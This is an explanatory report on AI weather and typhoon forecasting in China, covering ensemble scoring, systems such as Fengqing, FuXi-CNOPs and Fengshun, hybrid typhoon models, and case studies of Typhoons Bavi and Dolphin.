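An ensemble estimates the probability of an event by counting the members that predict it. If 12 of 51 members bring the storm's centre within 100 km of the city, the estimated probability is 12/51, or about 24%. This works only if the members are equally plausible and cover the real range of possibilities, so the estimate depends on how forecasters create the differences between them. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble varies the starting state and also makes random changes to the model's physics to account for the model's own errors. Networks like Pangu-Weather always give the same output for the same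 input, so Chinese teams have tried both varying the input and building a random element into the network itself.

### Scoring an ensemble

The usual score for an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For members X and an observed value y,

CRPS = average |X − y| − ½ × average |X − X′|

The first term is the members' average distance from what happened. The second is half the average distance between two randomly picked members, including cases where the same member is picked twice. A lower score is better.

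Take two members, 40 mm and 60 mm of rain, and an observed 50 mm. Each misses by 10, so the first term is 10. The four possible pairs differ by 0, 20, 20 and 0, an average of 10, and half of that is 5. The score is 10 − 5 = 5 mm. A single forecast of 60 mm has no second term to help it and scores 10. Other ensembles for the same 50 mm show what the score rewards:

| Members (mm) | Average miss | Half the average gap | CRPS |
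|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 58 and 62 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 40 and 60 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 and 100 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

Ensemble members clustered around a wrong value score almost as badly as a single wrong forecast, and members spread far too widely score even worse. The score does not reward spread in itself, since a single forecast of exactly 50 mm would have received a perfect score of 0.

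Training a network to minimise the CRPS also discourages the blurring seen in AI forecasts. In the earlier example, 100 mm of rain will fall in one of two places. A forecast of 50 mm in both has a CRPS of 50 at each place. An ensemble in which half the members put all the rain in one place and half put it in the other scores 50 − 25 = 25 at each. The network therefore scores better by producing distinct, sharp storms than by averaging them. ECMWF trained its AI ensemble this way.

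A second check compares the ensemble's spread with its actual error. The spread is the members' typical distance from their own average:

spread = √[ Σ|Fᵢ − F̄|² / N ]

where Fᵢ is one member's forecast, F̄ the average and N the number of members. If the real weather behaves like one more member, it should lie about as far from the average as the others do, so over many cases the spread should equal the error of the average. Say that typhoon positions in an ensemble typically lie 100 km from their mean after three days. If the real storms turn up 200 km from it, the ensemble is overconfident, and officials who trust a low probability of a hit will be caught out too often. The check means little for one storm. Nor is it enough alone, because a set of random August days from past years would pass it while forecasting nothing.

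### Fengqing and its ensemble

The CMA built its own global AI model, Fengqing, with Tsinghua University in 2024. The developers call the approach a hybrid of AI and physics. The network compresses weather patterns of several sizes into an internal representation, and its training loss includes an energy-conservation term, which Pangu-Weather and its contemporaries lacked. *Growing AI role in weather forecasts* (Zhao, 2025) reported that the CMA had rolled the model out nationwide by December 2025.

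Li, Gong and Cao (2026), in *Preliminary Evaluation the Operational Application Effect of "Fengqing"*, assessed the model's 2024 forecasts for China and the surrounding region. All three work at the National Meteorological Center, so the weather service was evaluating its own model. Forecasts of the 500-hectopascal pattern stayed useful beyond ten days. Temperature errors near the ground and about 1.5 km up were up to 37.66% lower than those of ECMWF's physics-based forecast. For heavy rain four to seven days ahead, the threat score was up to 43.53% higher. This score is the number of correct forecasts of an event divided by the number of times it was forecast or occurred. The evaluation also found that Fengqing needs more "activity" at longer lead times, meaning that its weather systems become too weak and smooth. This is a particular problem for an ensemble, because members that all fade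 towards the average resemble each other and give too small a spread.

The ensemble version, Fengqing-ENS V1.0, passed its operational review in October 2026. *“风清”AI全球短中期集合天气预报系统，过审！* (赵, 2026) reports results from forecasts for January 2025 to August 2026, a period the developers had kept out of training. The ensemble-average forecast of 500-hectopascal height stayed useful for 11.0 days. The article also reports that the CRPS and the ratio of spread to error were good, and that "some" measures were better than those of both ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and its AI ensemble.

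The announcement does not identify those measures or give the margins. It also omits the number of ensemble members, the grid spacing, the source of the starting states, and any result for rain or typhoons. ECMWF upgraded its AI ensemble during the test period, and Zhao does not specify which version Fengqing beat. Four organisations built the system: the National Meteorological Center, the Xiong'an Institute of Meteorological Artificial Intelligence, the National Meteorological Information Center and the computer maker Sugon. Experts from all four took part in the review, alongside others from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing and Shanghai weather bureaus.

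The 11.0 days are less impressive than they look beside FengWu's 10.75, because averaging an ensemble raises its anomaly correlation. Suppose any two members match each other as closely as each matches the real weather, with a correlation r. The average of N members then has a correlation with the real weather of

r / √[ (1 + (N − 1) × r) / N ]

With r = 0.36 and 50 members, this comes to about 0.59. An ensemble average can therefore be at about the 0.6 threshold days after its individual members fell below it. A blurred single forecast gets some of the same benefit, so the comparison with FengWu is not clean either way. The useful range of ECMWF's ensemble average over the same twenty months would settle the matter, but 赵's report does not include it.

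A brief by 界面新闻, *超算互联网助天气预报系统“风清”运行* (2026), says the system is already running and outperforms ECMWF's AI ensemble overall. 赵 says more cautiously that it is ready for operational use and does better on some measures. Without published scores, 赵's account is more credible.

### FuXi-CNOPs: searching for the errors that matter

Adding random noise to the starting state is the simplest way to make an ensemble, but it works badly. Most small random errors fade or grow slowly, so the members follow nearly the same track, and forecasters need a huge number of them to catch the few that diverge. Researchers generated 2,000 members for FuXi, using differences between successive forecasts as the starting errors.

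Duan Wansuo's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Li Hao's at Fudan University instead search for the errors that grow fastest. They call these conditional nonlinear optimal perturbations (CNOPs), and the system FuXi-CNOPs. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *A Synergistic Approach*, describe the method. *Advances in Atmospheric Sciences* published the work in its ninth issue of 2026. The problem is to find the starting error δ that maximises

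J(δ) = ‖M(x₀ + δ) − M(x₀)‖, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x₀ is the starting state and M is FuXi, run 12 hours ahead. J measures the energy of the wind differences at the end of the run, within a box around the storm's track with a margin of 5 degrees on each side. The team set ε, the limit on the energy of the starting error in wind and temperature, at 0.21 joules per kilogram of air. Without a limit the problem would have no sensible answer, because a larger error would nearly always produce a larger difference.

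A toy atmosphere described by only two numbers illustrates the search for the starting error that grows largest. Suppose the model triples any error in the first number and halves any error in the second, and the starting error can have a total size of at most 1. An error of (0.6, 0.8) becomes (1.8, 0.4), with a size of about 1.84. An error of (1, 0) becomes (3, 0), with a size of 3, which is the largest possible. FuXi's starting state has tens of millions of numbers, so it is impossible to test every possible error one by one.

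The procedure goes like this:

1. Run FuXi from the unaltered starting state. This is the control forecast.
2. Add a small trial error, run FuXi again for 12 hours and compute J.
3. Calculate how J would change if each number in the starting error were slightly larger or smaller. Neural-network software already does this during training, to adjust the parameters. Here the parameters stay fixed and the computer adjusts the weather.
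4. Change the error in the direction that raises J, keep it within the limit, and repeat until J stops rising. The result is the first CNOP.
5. Search again, allowing only errors orthogonal to the first, so that the new pattern cannot be a copy of the old one. Continue until there are 15 patterns.
6. Add each pattern to the starting state to make one member, and subtract it to make another. With the control, that gives 31 members. Run them all for five days.

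An AI model helps most in step 3. With a physics-based model, the CNOP search takes many computationally demanding runs and specially written code to obtain the gradients. ECMWF's ensemble uses a related method, singular vectors, which assumes that errors grow in proportion to their size. The CNOP search doesn't need that assumption because it runs the full model.

The search may find patterns of small errors to which the atmosphere itself is sensitive, or only quirks of FuXi. For Typhoon Chanthu in 2021, the patterns were concentrated in the storm's spiral rainbands, next to the edge of the subtropical high, which is where a meteorologist would look. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) provides better evidence that the sensitivity is real. It put CNOPs computed with FuXi into a physics-based model, where they also grew quickly, and faster than random errors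 or differences between successive forecasts.

Li and colleagues compared FuXi-CNOPs with ECMWF's 51-member physics-based ensemble in 91 cases from 2018 to 2023, all later than FuXi's training data. The cases came from 62 storms, 35 in the western North Pacific (51 cases) and 27 in the Atlantic (40 cases), though news reports describe all 62 as typhoons. The results were similar in both oceans.

Up to 12 hours ahead, FuXi-CNOPs and the ECMWF ensemble were about equally accurate. From 24 hours, the average track of FuXi-CNOPs was closer to the real one, and the difference was statistically significant at the 90% level from 36 to 120 hours. FuXi-CNOPs reduced track error by up to 32.33% and CRPS by up to 29.2%. Both systems had a spread close to their error. ECMWF's forecast storms tended to move too slowly and to the left of their actual paths, while FuXi's had almost no such bias, so part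 of the gain comes from the FuXi model itself rather than from the way the ensemble members were made.

The results were less favorable to FuXi-CNOPs for the forecasts most relevant to evacuation, which give the probability that a storm will strike a given place. The two ensembles had similar average errors, but FuXi-CNOPs was slightly worse at distinguishing the places the storm struck from those it missed.

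The starting states were more realistic than in most tests of AI models. The team began each forecast from a 12-hour FuXi forecast, which had itself started from ERA5. ERA5 includes some observations made after the time it describes, but the newest measurement was still about three hours older than the official start of the forecast. A run from an operational analysis is still the more important test.

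Cutting the ensemble from 51 members to 31 matters less than the press coverage suggests, because FuXi runs take little computing power and the 15 searches add work that the member count leaves out. A smaller ensemble also gives coarser probabilities, in steps of about 3% instead of 2%. It is more impressive that 31 well-chosen members achieved a proper spread, although they represent only errors in the starting state. According to Xinhua's *人工智能预报新系统让台风路径预判更靠谱* (2026), the team plans to account for errors in the model itself and then extend the method to typhoon intensity and heavy rain.

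### Three weeks ahead and more

Ensembles cannot predict the weather in Nanning on a particular day next month. In an interview with 第一财经 (2026), Chao Qingchen, director of the CMA's National Climate Center, put the limit for day-by-day forecasts at about seven to ten days. Beyond that, she said, the useful information comes from parts of the climate that change slowly, such as sea temperature, snow cover and the monsoon. These make some conditions more likely over a whole week or month, so long-range forecasters predict averages and probabilities.

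Fengshun is the CMA's AI model for this range, built with Fudan University. It follows FuXi-S2S, a version of FuXi that forecasts up to 42 days ahead, and Fengshun forecasts in daily steps. An encoder condenses the two most recent days of weather into a short description and produces a bell-shaped probability distribution of plausible changes to that description. Inside the network, the model draws a change at random, adds it to the description and decodes the result into a forecast. Each draw makes one ensemble member, so a larger ensemble needs only more draws.

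By the end of June 2025, Fengshun had correctly predicted where July's rain belt would lie in North China, but for August it did worse than physics-based models. Lu Bo, who co-leads the Fengshun team, told Zhao about both results. Two months are far too few to judge the model by.

*Assessment of Pentad-Scale Prediction Skill of the Fengshun Model* (Liu, Xin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include the model's developers, makes a longer comparison, covering midsummer temperatures in China from 2017 to 2021. It compares Fengshun's forecasts of five-day averages with those of ECMWF's long-range physics-based model. Fengshun's anomaly correlation was 18.4% higher overall and 260% higher at a lead time of 30 days. The 30-day gain is hard to interpret without the starting value. For example, a rise from 0.05 to 0.18 would be 260%, but both values are far below the level that meteorologists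 consider useful. Fengshun was relatively weak at 10 to 15 days. The team suspects that by then the starting state has lost its influence and the model gets too little information about the land and sea surface to replace it.

ECMWF runs a public contest, the AI Weather Quest, that removes any chance of tuning a model to known results. Each week, teams submit forecasts for days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32, before the weather happens. They divide the usual range of temperature, pressure or rainfall into five equally likely bands and give a probability for each. The ranked probability score adds up the squared differences between the cumulative forecast probabilities and the cumulative outcome, much as the CRPS does for continuous values, and the skill score compares it with always forecasting 20% for every band:

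skill = 1 − score of forecast / score of the 20% forecast

A skill of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the long-term odds. For example, a forecast might give the five bands, from driest to wettest, chances of 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40%. If the week falls in the wettest band, the forecast's score is 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.57, against 1.2 for a forecast of 20% for each band, so the skill is about 0.53. If the week falls in the driest band, the skill is −0.64, so a bold forecast loses more skill when it is wrong than it gains when it is right.

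Fengshun's team came second among 35 teams in autumn 2025, according to ECMWF's *SON Awards Webinar* (2025). It entered the basic Fengshun, FengshunAdjust, which combines several AI versions, and FengshunHybrid, which adds ECMWF's physics-based forecast. FengshunHybrid did better for the first of the two periods, and the AI-only FengshunAdjust did better for the second. In the winter round, the team dropped out of the top three for forecasts three weeks ahead. According to ECMWF's news release on the winter results, an entry led by an engineer at the Jiangsu Climate Center took second place, and its rainfall method runs in under ten seconds on an ordinary computer.

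A Microsoft-led team won both rounds with a system that uses machine learning to correct ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed the first six months, found that the winning system was significantly better than ECMWF's uncorrected forecast for every variable. The best purely AI model and the best hybrid (Fengshun's) seldom were, except for rain, where the standard to beat is low. In a test on 2024 forecasts, one component of the winning system had a skill of 0.19 for temperature at the shorter lead time and only 0.04 for rain. That is enough to slightly improve a reservoir operator's odds, but far too little to act on for a single town.

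In their answers on ECMWF's page for the team, *CMAandFDU*, Fengshun's developers reported that the ERA5 data reached them six days late, so a forecast for day 19 was effectively a forecast for day 25. This reduced the accuracy of their live forecasts. They also said that the forecasts smoothed out detail and had limited skill for rain, and their webinar slides show two weeks in which FengshunAdjust's pressure forecasts were badly wrong. They plan to switch to ECMWF's live starting states.

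### El Niño

El Niño is the most valuable thing for a seasonal forecaster to get right, but AI forecasts of it warrant caution. It comes every two to seven years, so four decades of ERA5 contain perhaps a dozen examples, only a few of them strong. It also arises in the ocean, which the models in the previous section do not simulate. An early AI ensemble without an ocean model, described in *Sub-seasonal forecasting with a large ensemble of deep-learning weather prediction models* (2021), missed the start of a weak El Niño in 2018, while ECMWF's ensemble, which includes an ocean model, forecast temperatures in the El Niño region well. The Fengshun team has since built a version that includes the ocean, land and sea ice, which Zhou, Chen and colleagues describe in *A machine learning model for skillful climate system prediction* (2025).

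Models designed to predict El Niño have done better. PreventionWeb's *Chinese researchers develop new AI model for El Nino predictions* reports one that outperformed physics-based models, particularly in the west-central Pacific. Combining the two kinds of model gave even more accurate predictions for El Niños centred in the central or eastern Pacific.

The Niño 3.4 index, the standard measure of El Niño, is the departure of sea temperature from normal in a stretch of the equatorial Pacific. In June 2026 it stood at 1.55 °C. On 10 July, *国家海洋环境预报中心：2026年秋冬季将形成超强厄尔尼诺事件* (操, 2026) reported that physics-based, statistical and AI models, both Chinese and foreign, agreed closely on a peak of 2 to 3 °C in autumn or winter. The models correctly predicted a very strong event, but by September the index was already 2.84 °C, and the National Marine Environmental Forecasting Center had raised its expected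 peak to around 3.5 °C, according to *Heightened vigilance needed in spring and summer 2027* (Li and Li, 2026). The National Climate Center, whose September figure was 0.1 °C higher, measured 3.34 °C in October.

Agreement between three kinds of model was therefore a poor guide to the size of the error. The spread problem also occurs on a scale of months, since forecasts that cluster tightly can all be too low. 操's report gives one range for all the models, so it does not show whether the AI models were more accurate than the rest.

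Predicting the local effects was harder than predicting the warming. In the same July forecast, the centre expected fewer but stronger typhoons than normal, but by 1 September far more than normal had formed. The centre also predicted unusually heavy rain and a high risk of extreme floods in the Yangtze basin in the summer of 2027.

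## Predicting a typhoon's path and strength

A typhoon forecast mainly predicts the storm's track, which is the path of its centre, and its intensity, which is the speed of its strongest sustained winds. Air currents thousands of kilometres across largely determine the track, while the intensity depends on a ring of cloud that is often less than 100 km wide. AI weather models have become very good at predicting tracks, but most still greatly underestimate intensity.

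### How the subtropical high steers a typhoon

A typhoon drifts with the air around it. In summer, the air over the western North Pacific mostly circulates clockwise around the subtropical high. On the high's southern side, the wind blows from the east and carries typhoons towards China. At the western end, the wind turns north, and the storms turn with it. A typhoon that gets far enough north meets the westerly winds and curves away towards Korea or Japan. The Earth's rotation adds a slow north-westward drift.

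Where a typhoon lands therefore depends on how far west the high extends and when it retreats, and a small error in forecasting either can greatly change the predicted landfall. A storm moving west at 20 km/h covers 240 km in 12 hours, so if it turns north half a day later than forecast, it may hit a coast it was expected to miss.

Niu Zeyi, a researcher at the CMA's Shanghai Typhoon Institute, said that the high's position and shape are hard to predict, "yet that is exactly where AI models shine", according to China Daily's *AI-enhanced weather forecasting boosts disaster preparedness in China* (2026). One reason is probably that the high is so large. A high 3,000 km across spans more than a hundred boxes of a 28 km grid, so blurring its edge by a box or two changes the steering wind very little. Another is probably that the models have more examples to learn from, since the high appears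 in every summer of the ERA5 archive, while violent typhoons are rare.

Shi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of AI and NWP models*, concluded that Pangu-Weather's better track forecasts may stem from superior starting conditions. But FuXi also did better than the institute's physics-based Shanghai Typhoon Model in 2024, when both started from ECMWF's analysis. Niu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning (ML)–Physics Fusion Model Outperforms Both Physics-Only and ML-Only Models*, found that the two models' track errors were similar for the first two days, but by day five FuXi's average error was 296.6 km and the Shanghai model's was 501.4 km. Most of that gap must therefore come from the forecasting itself.

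### Why the strongest winds are harder to predict

A typhoon gets its energy from warm sea water. Humid air spirals inwards, rises in the eyewall (the ring of thunderclouds around the calm eye) and releases heat as its moisture condenses. This heat lowers the surface pressure, which draws in more air. The air spins faster as it nears the centre, like a skater pulling in her arms, so the strongest winds are in the eyewall, typically a few tens of kilometres from the centre.

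A 28 km grid can barely represent this ring. Suppose half of a grid box lies in the eyewall, with winds of 50 metres per second, and the other half lies outside it, with winds of 30. The box's average is 40, so the grid understates the eyewall wind by 10 metres per second before the forecast begins. The gap is often larger. For Typhoon Yagi on 6 September 2024, ERA5 has a maximum wind of 25.5 metres per second, compared with 43.5 in the Shanghai institute's 9 km reconstruction. A network trained on ERA5 therefore learns from typhoons that are already too weak, and the blurring described earlier weakens them further.

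Shi and colleagues found that Pangu-Weather's forecasts of a storm's intensity and structure barely respond to the starting conditions. The model predicts much the same weak storm even when it starts from better observations.

Google's WeatherNext Cyclones is the exception, and it casts doubt on the usual explanation. Its grid spacing is also 28 km, yet in its developers' tests on storms from 2023 and 2024 it predicted intensity better than specialised high-resolution models. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that even a version with a 111 km grid performs very well, and calls the reason an open research question. The main difference from FuXi or Pangu-Weather is that Google trained its model on the records of nearly 5,000 past storms, including their maximum winds, as well as on global weather data.

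Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the strongest winds on weather maps from FGN, a Google model of the same type, were too weak. But the maps showed a realistic relationship between wind and pressure, with stronger winds in storms that had lower central pressure. A coarse map may therefore contain enough information to work out a typhoon's strength, even though it cannot show the strongest winds. If so, the Chinese developers could improve their intensity forecasts by adding storm records to the training data, without needing a finer grid.

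### Shanghai's hybrid model

The Shanghai Typhoon Institute took another route and combined the two kinds of model. Its physics-based model covers China and the western North Pacific with a 9 km grid. In 2024 the institute connected it to FuXi through spectral nudging, a technique that pulls the broad weather patterns in one model towards those in another:

new value = physics value + ω × (AI value − physics value), large scales only

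ω is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the pull. The computer splits the difference between the two forecasts into waves of different lengths and uses only those long enough that no more than eight fit across the model's area. That area is about 8,600 km wide, so the shortest east-west wave that FuXi can influence is about 1,070 km long, which is far larger than a typhoon's core.

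Suppose the physics-based model has a steering wind of 6 metres per second around a storm whose own winds reach 45, while FuXi has a steering wind of 4 and storm winds of 25. With ω at 0.5, the hybrid's steering wind becomes 6 + 0.5 × (4 − 6) = 5 metres per second, and the storm's own winds stay at 45. The hybrid's track therefore moves towards FuXi's, but its typhoon stays as strong as in the physics-based model.

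The institute applies the pull gradually. If nothing else changed, the difference between the two models would shrink to about 37% of its previous size every six hours, FuXi's time step. The pull affects only wind and temperature, because earlier work had shown that applying it to humidity weakens simulated typhoons. FuXi does not predict sea temperature, so the hybrid takes it from ECMWF.

An earlier paper, *ML-Physical Fusion Models Are Accelerating the Paradigm Shift in Operational Typhoon Forecasting* (2025), tested the hybrid on two super typhoons, Yagi and Krathon. Niu and colleagues then tested it on the whole 2024 season, which is much better evidence. Compared with FuXi alone, the hybrid reduced the average track error by 16.5% at three days and 5.2% at five, and the intensity error by 59.7% and 47.6%. Across lead times, the typical intensity error was about 7.5 metres per second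 for the hybrid, 10 for ECMWF's physics-based forecast and 15 for FuXi, which the team described as having no useful skill.

The improvement in tracks came mostly from storms that never reached land. FuXi occasionally predicted a path for one of these that was far from its actual course, and the hybrid made such errors less often. For typhoons that reached land, the two had similar track errors. So for an official on the Chinese coast, the hybrid improves on FuXi mainly in predicting how strong the wind will be, and much less in predicting where the storm will arrive. The 5.2% gain at five days is also based on only 35 forecasts, several of them for the same storms, and could easily be due to chance.

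A finer grid also helps in forecasting strength. When the team reran one forecast of Yagi with 3 km spacing, the track hardly changed but the winds were closer to those observed. This is consistent with FuXi controlling the steering and the physics-based model controlling the core, although a single run can't prove it.

In 2025 the institute replaced FuXi with ECMWF's AIFS, a European AI model, for the steering in China's best-documented typhoon hybrid. AIFS had an average five-day track error of 239.2 km in 2024.

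### Haisi, a fast imitation of the hybrid

The hybrid still has to solve the physical equations, and nudging adds 20 to 30% to its running time. CCTV's *全程锁定，看人工智能如何赋能台风精准监测* (July 2026) described Haisi, a surrogate model, which is a fast neural network trained to imitate the output of a slower simulation. Niu Zeyi said Haisi was trained on the hybrid's data and produces 15-day forecasts of a typhoon's track, intensity and structure within minutes.

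Haisi probably grew out of a system that Niu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Shanghai Typhoon Model (ISTM)*, describe, though they do not use the name Haisi. ISTM takes a coarse weather map and produces a detailed one in two stages:

1. A first network predicts the average detailed map that would fit the coarse one. It is trained on squared error, so the result is too smooth.
2. A second network, a diffusion model, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible pattern of missing detail remains. Adding this pattern to the smooth map gives the forecast.

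The random start also lets the second stage produce a different forecast each time it runs, which gives an ensemble. If the smooth map has a maximum wind of 35 metres per second, three runs might add 3, 8 and 12 at that point, giving forecasts of 38, 43 and 47 metres per second.

The training data came from the Shanghai model, which the institute ran continuously for each year from 2021 to 2024. The team nudged these runs towards ERA5 and fed in recorded pressures, winds and sizes of real typhoons, so that the storms in the data were about as strong as the real ones. The first network needed these examples. A version trained without any typhoons and tested on Yagi, from a month kept out of training, produced a maximum wind of 26.7 metres per second, hardly better than ERA5's 25.5.

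ISTM produces a five-day forecast in 3 minutes on one GPU, compared with 66 minutes on 2,240 processor cores for the hybrid. But the published test of ISTM on live AIFS forecasts covers only two typhoons, Danas and Podul, both from 2025. For Podul, ISTM reproduced the observed strengthening, while AIFS predicted too weak a storm. ISTM's track forecast was slightly worse than AIFS's on the first day and better after 108 hours.

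The 15-day range deserves some caution because the Shanghai model itself runs for only five days. ISTM can go further because it adds detail to each map of a global forecast, however far ahead that forecast goes, and does not move the weather forward in time. If Haisi works the same way, its day-ten track is essentially the global model's, and an error in that track would put a realistic-looking typhoon in the wrong place. CCTV's report gives no error figures for Haisi at any lead time.

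### Bavi: the AI models were right

Before Typhoon Bavi arrived in July 2026, forecasters broadly agreed that it would head west, turn north near Taiwan and land in Zhejiang, but they disagreed about how close to Taiwan it would pass. *巴威路徑「AI vs 傳統預報」結果出爐！專家一張圖掀熱議* (林, 2026) compares the forecasts. ECMWF's physics-based model and the regional model WRF predicted a path along or just off Taiwan's northern coast. The AI models AIFS and Google's FNV3 put the path further north, between the sea off northern Taiwan and the southern East China Sea. On 11 July Bavi took the northern route.

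The evidence for that verdict is a map of the storm's path that the Taiwanese meteorologist 賈新興 posted on Facebook. 林 gives no distances, so readers can't tell how far off the physics-based models were. The article also appeared before Bavi reached the mainland, so it can't show whose landfall forecast was most accurate.

At a government press conference in October, Niu Zeyi, who helped to develop the Shanghai hybrid, said it had placed the landfall near Yuhuan 108 hours ahead, or around 7 July (Science and Technology Daily, *巧用AI“追风测雨”*, 2026). He gave no error in kilometres. In the 2024 tests, the hybrid's average track error was still within 200 km at that lead time, so a forecast "near Yuhuan" would be a good result but not an astonishing one. If the hybrid was still using AIFS in 2026, the two had the same steering, so the hybrid's success may not be independent of AIFS's.

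Ye Longbin, chief forecaster at the observatory in the coastal Fujian city of Xiamen, also credited AI for the accuracy of the Bavi forecasts. He said in Xiamen Daily's *厦门气象部门运用AI智能体辅助天气预报* (2026) that it had captured the changing shape of the subtropical high very well.

### Dolphin: the AI models disagreed

Four weeks later, on 3 August, TVBS's *天氣／白海豚有2走法 AI估北轉、傳統模式喊西行對台影響大* reported that AI models predicted Dolphin would turn north after passing Okinawa, while most conventional models predicted it would move west to China. Dolphin would continue west along the southern side of the high-pressure system if the system held its position, but would follow its western edge north if the system withdrew eastwards.

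Newtalk's *白海豚颱風路徑要轉彎了？* (2026) identified the AI models as AIFS and FNV3, and dated their change of course to 2 August. A day later, 陳 (2026), in *白海豚颱風「飄向北方」 Google AI估大角度轉彎*, reported FNV3's latest ensemble along with an explanation from the meteorologist 林得恩. He expected the high to start retreating on Friday 7 August, which would slow the storm, and Saturday to be the turning point. With the claim by FengWu's commercial operator, Techwind, that Hall and Yang reported after the landfall, the sequence is as follows:

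| Date of forecast | Model | Forecast for Dolphin |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 August | AIFS and FNV3 (AI) | Turn of about 90 degrees to the north over the East China Sea, then towards Korea |
| 3 August | ECMWF (physics-based) | West to the coast of northern Fujian or Zhejiang |
| 4 August | FNV3 (AI) | Sharp turn north on 8 August, passing off the Chinese coast towards Korea |
| About 4 August | FengWu (AI) | Landfall within 30 km and 30 minutes of the actual place and time |
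| 9 August | Observed | Landfall at Yuhuan in Zhejiang at about 5:30 p.m. |

Ye's remark that AI had at one stage predicted a right-angle turn north for Dolphin, while physics-based models still did fairly well, fits the forecasts of 2 to 4 August. He did not name the AI model, but AIFS and FNV3 are the obvious candidates. If Techwind's account is right, FengWu was predicting a landfall in Zhejiang on about the same day that FNV3 was predicting a path to Korea. In that case, the AI models disagreed with each other, and both Ye and Techwind can be right.

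Ye attributed the mistake to Dolphin's unusual origin. It formed further east than any other typhoon to land in China since 1951, so an AI model trained on past weather had almost nothing similar to learn from. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why FengWu, trained on much the same archive, would have avoided the mistake. Dolphin's origin also matters less than what the high did in the week of the landfall, and AI models are supposed to be good at predicting the high's position. Niu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that AI models do worse than physics-based ones on typhoons that turn suddenly. With Dolphin, by contrast, the models predicted a sudden turn that didn't happen.

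The AI ensembles were less wrong than their main tracks. According to Newtalk, the tracks in the AIFS and FNV3 ensembles were still widely scattered on 3 August, and only some had shifted to a turn in the East China Sea. A forecaster looking at the whole set would have seen that the outcome was uncertain and that eastern China was still at risk.

### Errors over whole seasons

Averages over many storms give a better picture of how the models compare. The table below combines the 2024 results from Niu and colleagues with figures from the Met Office and Google DeepMind. The Met Office's *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025* checks the British weather service's global physics-based model. The Google DeepMind figures are approximate readings from a graph.

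| Model | Type | Storms | Average track error at 3 days | At 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Typhoon Model | Physics-based | Western North Pacific, 2024 | – | 501 km |
| FuXi | AI | Western North Pacific, 2024 | – | 297 km |
| AIFS | AI | Western North Pacific, 2024 | – | 239 km |
| Met Office | Physics-based | Western North Pacific, 2025 | 156 km | 477 km |
| Met Office | Physics-based | Western North Pacific, 2020–24 | 191 km | 421 km |
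| WeatherNext Cyclones | AI | Worldwide, 2023–25 | About 100 km | – |

Only the first three rows are directly comparable, because storms are easier to predict in some years and oceans than in others. By the Met Office's own figures, for example, its model's three-day forecasts in 2025 were better than their recent average, but its five-day forecasts were worse. Most of the consistent error at five days was in timing. The model's storms lagged an average of 343 km behind the real ones along their path but lay only 23 km to one side. For a storm moving at 20 km/h, that lag is about 17 hours, which is a serious error for anyone planning an evacuation, even if the landfall point is right.

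Chalumeau and colleagues compared AI and physics-based forecasts of the same storms from 2025. Most of them work at the French research institute Inria or the insurer AXA, so they were not testing their own models. They converted each ensemble's predicted positions into a probability map and checked how much probability it gave to the storm's actual position. FGN beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms worldwide. Judging by the published scores, it gave the true position about 2.5 times as much probability on average. GenCast beat ECMWF's ensemble on 78% of the storms. An earlier version did so on 68% of storms from 2021 to 2023, but the sample and the ECMWF ensemble also changed between the two tests.

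The comparison leaves out 12 of the 53 storms in the sample because too few ensemble members produced a storm that the tracking program could match to the real one. The AI ensembles' uncertainty estimates were still inaccurate. The physics-based ensemble predicted peak winds more accurately, with an average error of less than 10% in either direction, while both AI models underestimated typhoon strength.

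Physics-based models have trouble with intensity too. The Met Office's three-day forecasts made storms in the western North Pacific too weak, with central pressure on average 11.5 hectopascals too high. According to Google DeepMind, WeatherNext Cyclones has a three-day error in maximum wind of about 11 knots, or 5.7 metres per second. The Shanghai hybrid's error is larger, at 7.5 metres per second, but the two figures cover different storms, and weather agencies average wind over different periods.

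An outside test supports most of Google's claims. A team at the University at Albany in New York State tested the model on 385 storms worldwide from June 2022 to May 2026, according to 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026). The model was more accurate than the US government's hurricane models at every lead time from one to five days, and beyond one day it was about as accurate as human forecasters. It also predicted rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 56 km/h within 24 hours, as reliably as existing tools and with fewer false alarms. But it tended to underestimate storms' peak strength, its range of probabilities was too narrow, and its accuracy varied by ocean.

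That last finding limits what Chinese forecasters can learn from the 2026 results available so far. In September, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reported that Google's model had the season's best track forecasts in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. The figures do not cover the western Pacific, where China's typhoons form. They came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center who also co-wrote Google's paper.

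Official forecasts in the region are also improving. The Japan Meteorological Agency's final review of the 2025 season, *2025年（令和7年）の台風について（確定）* (2026), reports a trend towards better track forecasts up to two days ahead. The agency's intensity forecasts up to three days ahead were the most accurate on record. Forecasters now see AI output, so part of any such improvement may be due to the AI models, and official forecasts are becoming less useful as an independent benchmark for those models.

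### How much one accurate forecast proves

Techwind's claim about Dolphin sounds extraordinary next to these averages, and for a forecast chosen in advance it would be. Suppose a model has an average error of 240 km at five days, about the same as AIFS in 2024, and that its errors follow a bell curve in every direction. The share of forecasts that fall within a distance R of the true position is then

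share = 1 − exp[ −(π/4) × (R / average error)² ]

For R = 30 km this is about 1.2%, or one forecast in 80.

But Techwind chose this forecast after Dolphin had landed. If five AI models were each run four times on the day in question, for three typhoons, they would produce 60 forecasts. If those forecasts were independent and each had a 1.2% chance of falling within 30 km, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.988⁶⁰, or about 52%. Somebody would therefore have a near-perfect forecast to advertise in about half of all such seasons, even if no model was better than the others. Real forecasts are not independent, since runs made six hours apart tend to have similar errors, and this lowers the chance. But a company can also choose whether to advertise its four-day or five-day forecast, depending on which was better, and this raises the chance again.

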